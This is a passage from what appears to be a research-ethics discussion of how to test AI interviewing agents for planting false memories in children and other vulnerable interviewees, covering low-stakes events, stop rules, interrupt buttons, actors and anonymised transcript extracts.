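Some of these experiments would be wrong to run on the people who most need protection. A researcher cannot deliberately mislead a child about suspected abuse, because the child may come to believe the suggestion and any later evidence could be challenged. A person with dementia may remember a false detail but forget being told that it was false. Some people with intellectual disabilities may agree to take part for the same reason they agree with leading questions. Telling participants the truth afterwards may not fully correct their memories, since warnings reduce the misinformation effect without removing it.

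Leaving vulnerable people out of every test is also risky, because the first child or patient the agent interviewed would be in a real case, where nobody would know which of their answers were true.

Researchers can reduce the risk by choosing events that do not matter to the participant, as the Gudjonsson scale does. *Evaluating autobiographical skills and their relationship with suggestibility in children* gives the example of asking whether a boy's bicycle was damaged when it fell. A child who wrongly remembers a damaged bicycle comes to little harm, but the result may not apply to frightening or shameful events.

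An experiment can also avoid planned deception. The researchers show participants a harmless event, give the agent neutral instructions and count any false details that arise. Any suggestion is then the agent's mistake, and the researchers have good reason to expect few such mistakes because the agent has already passed the simulated tests. They can start with adults, move on to older children, and stop if the agent produces more false details than a trained human interviewer does. Ivey and colleagues gave their adult participants a button to tell the interviewer to change its line of questioning, which also sent a record to the researchers. But some participants, including children, may be unwilling to press a button, so an independent monitor should also be able to interrupt.

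Other designs keep vulnerable people out of the conversation. Zhang and colleagues had a researcher play the interviewee, so GPT-4o wrote its follow-up questions without seeing recruited participants' sensitive answers. An actor trained to behave like a reluctant child could also test an agent. Researchers can also give an agent anonymised extracts from past interviews and ask for the next question, as Järvilehto and colleagues did, so that no child hears it. This method comes closest to real cases, but it tests one question at a time, and GPT-4 did far better on single questions than in a whole interview.
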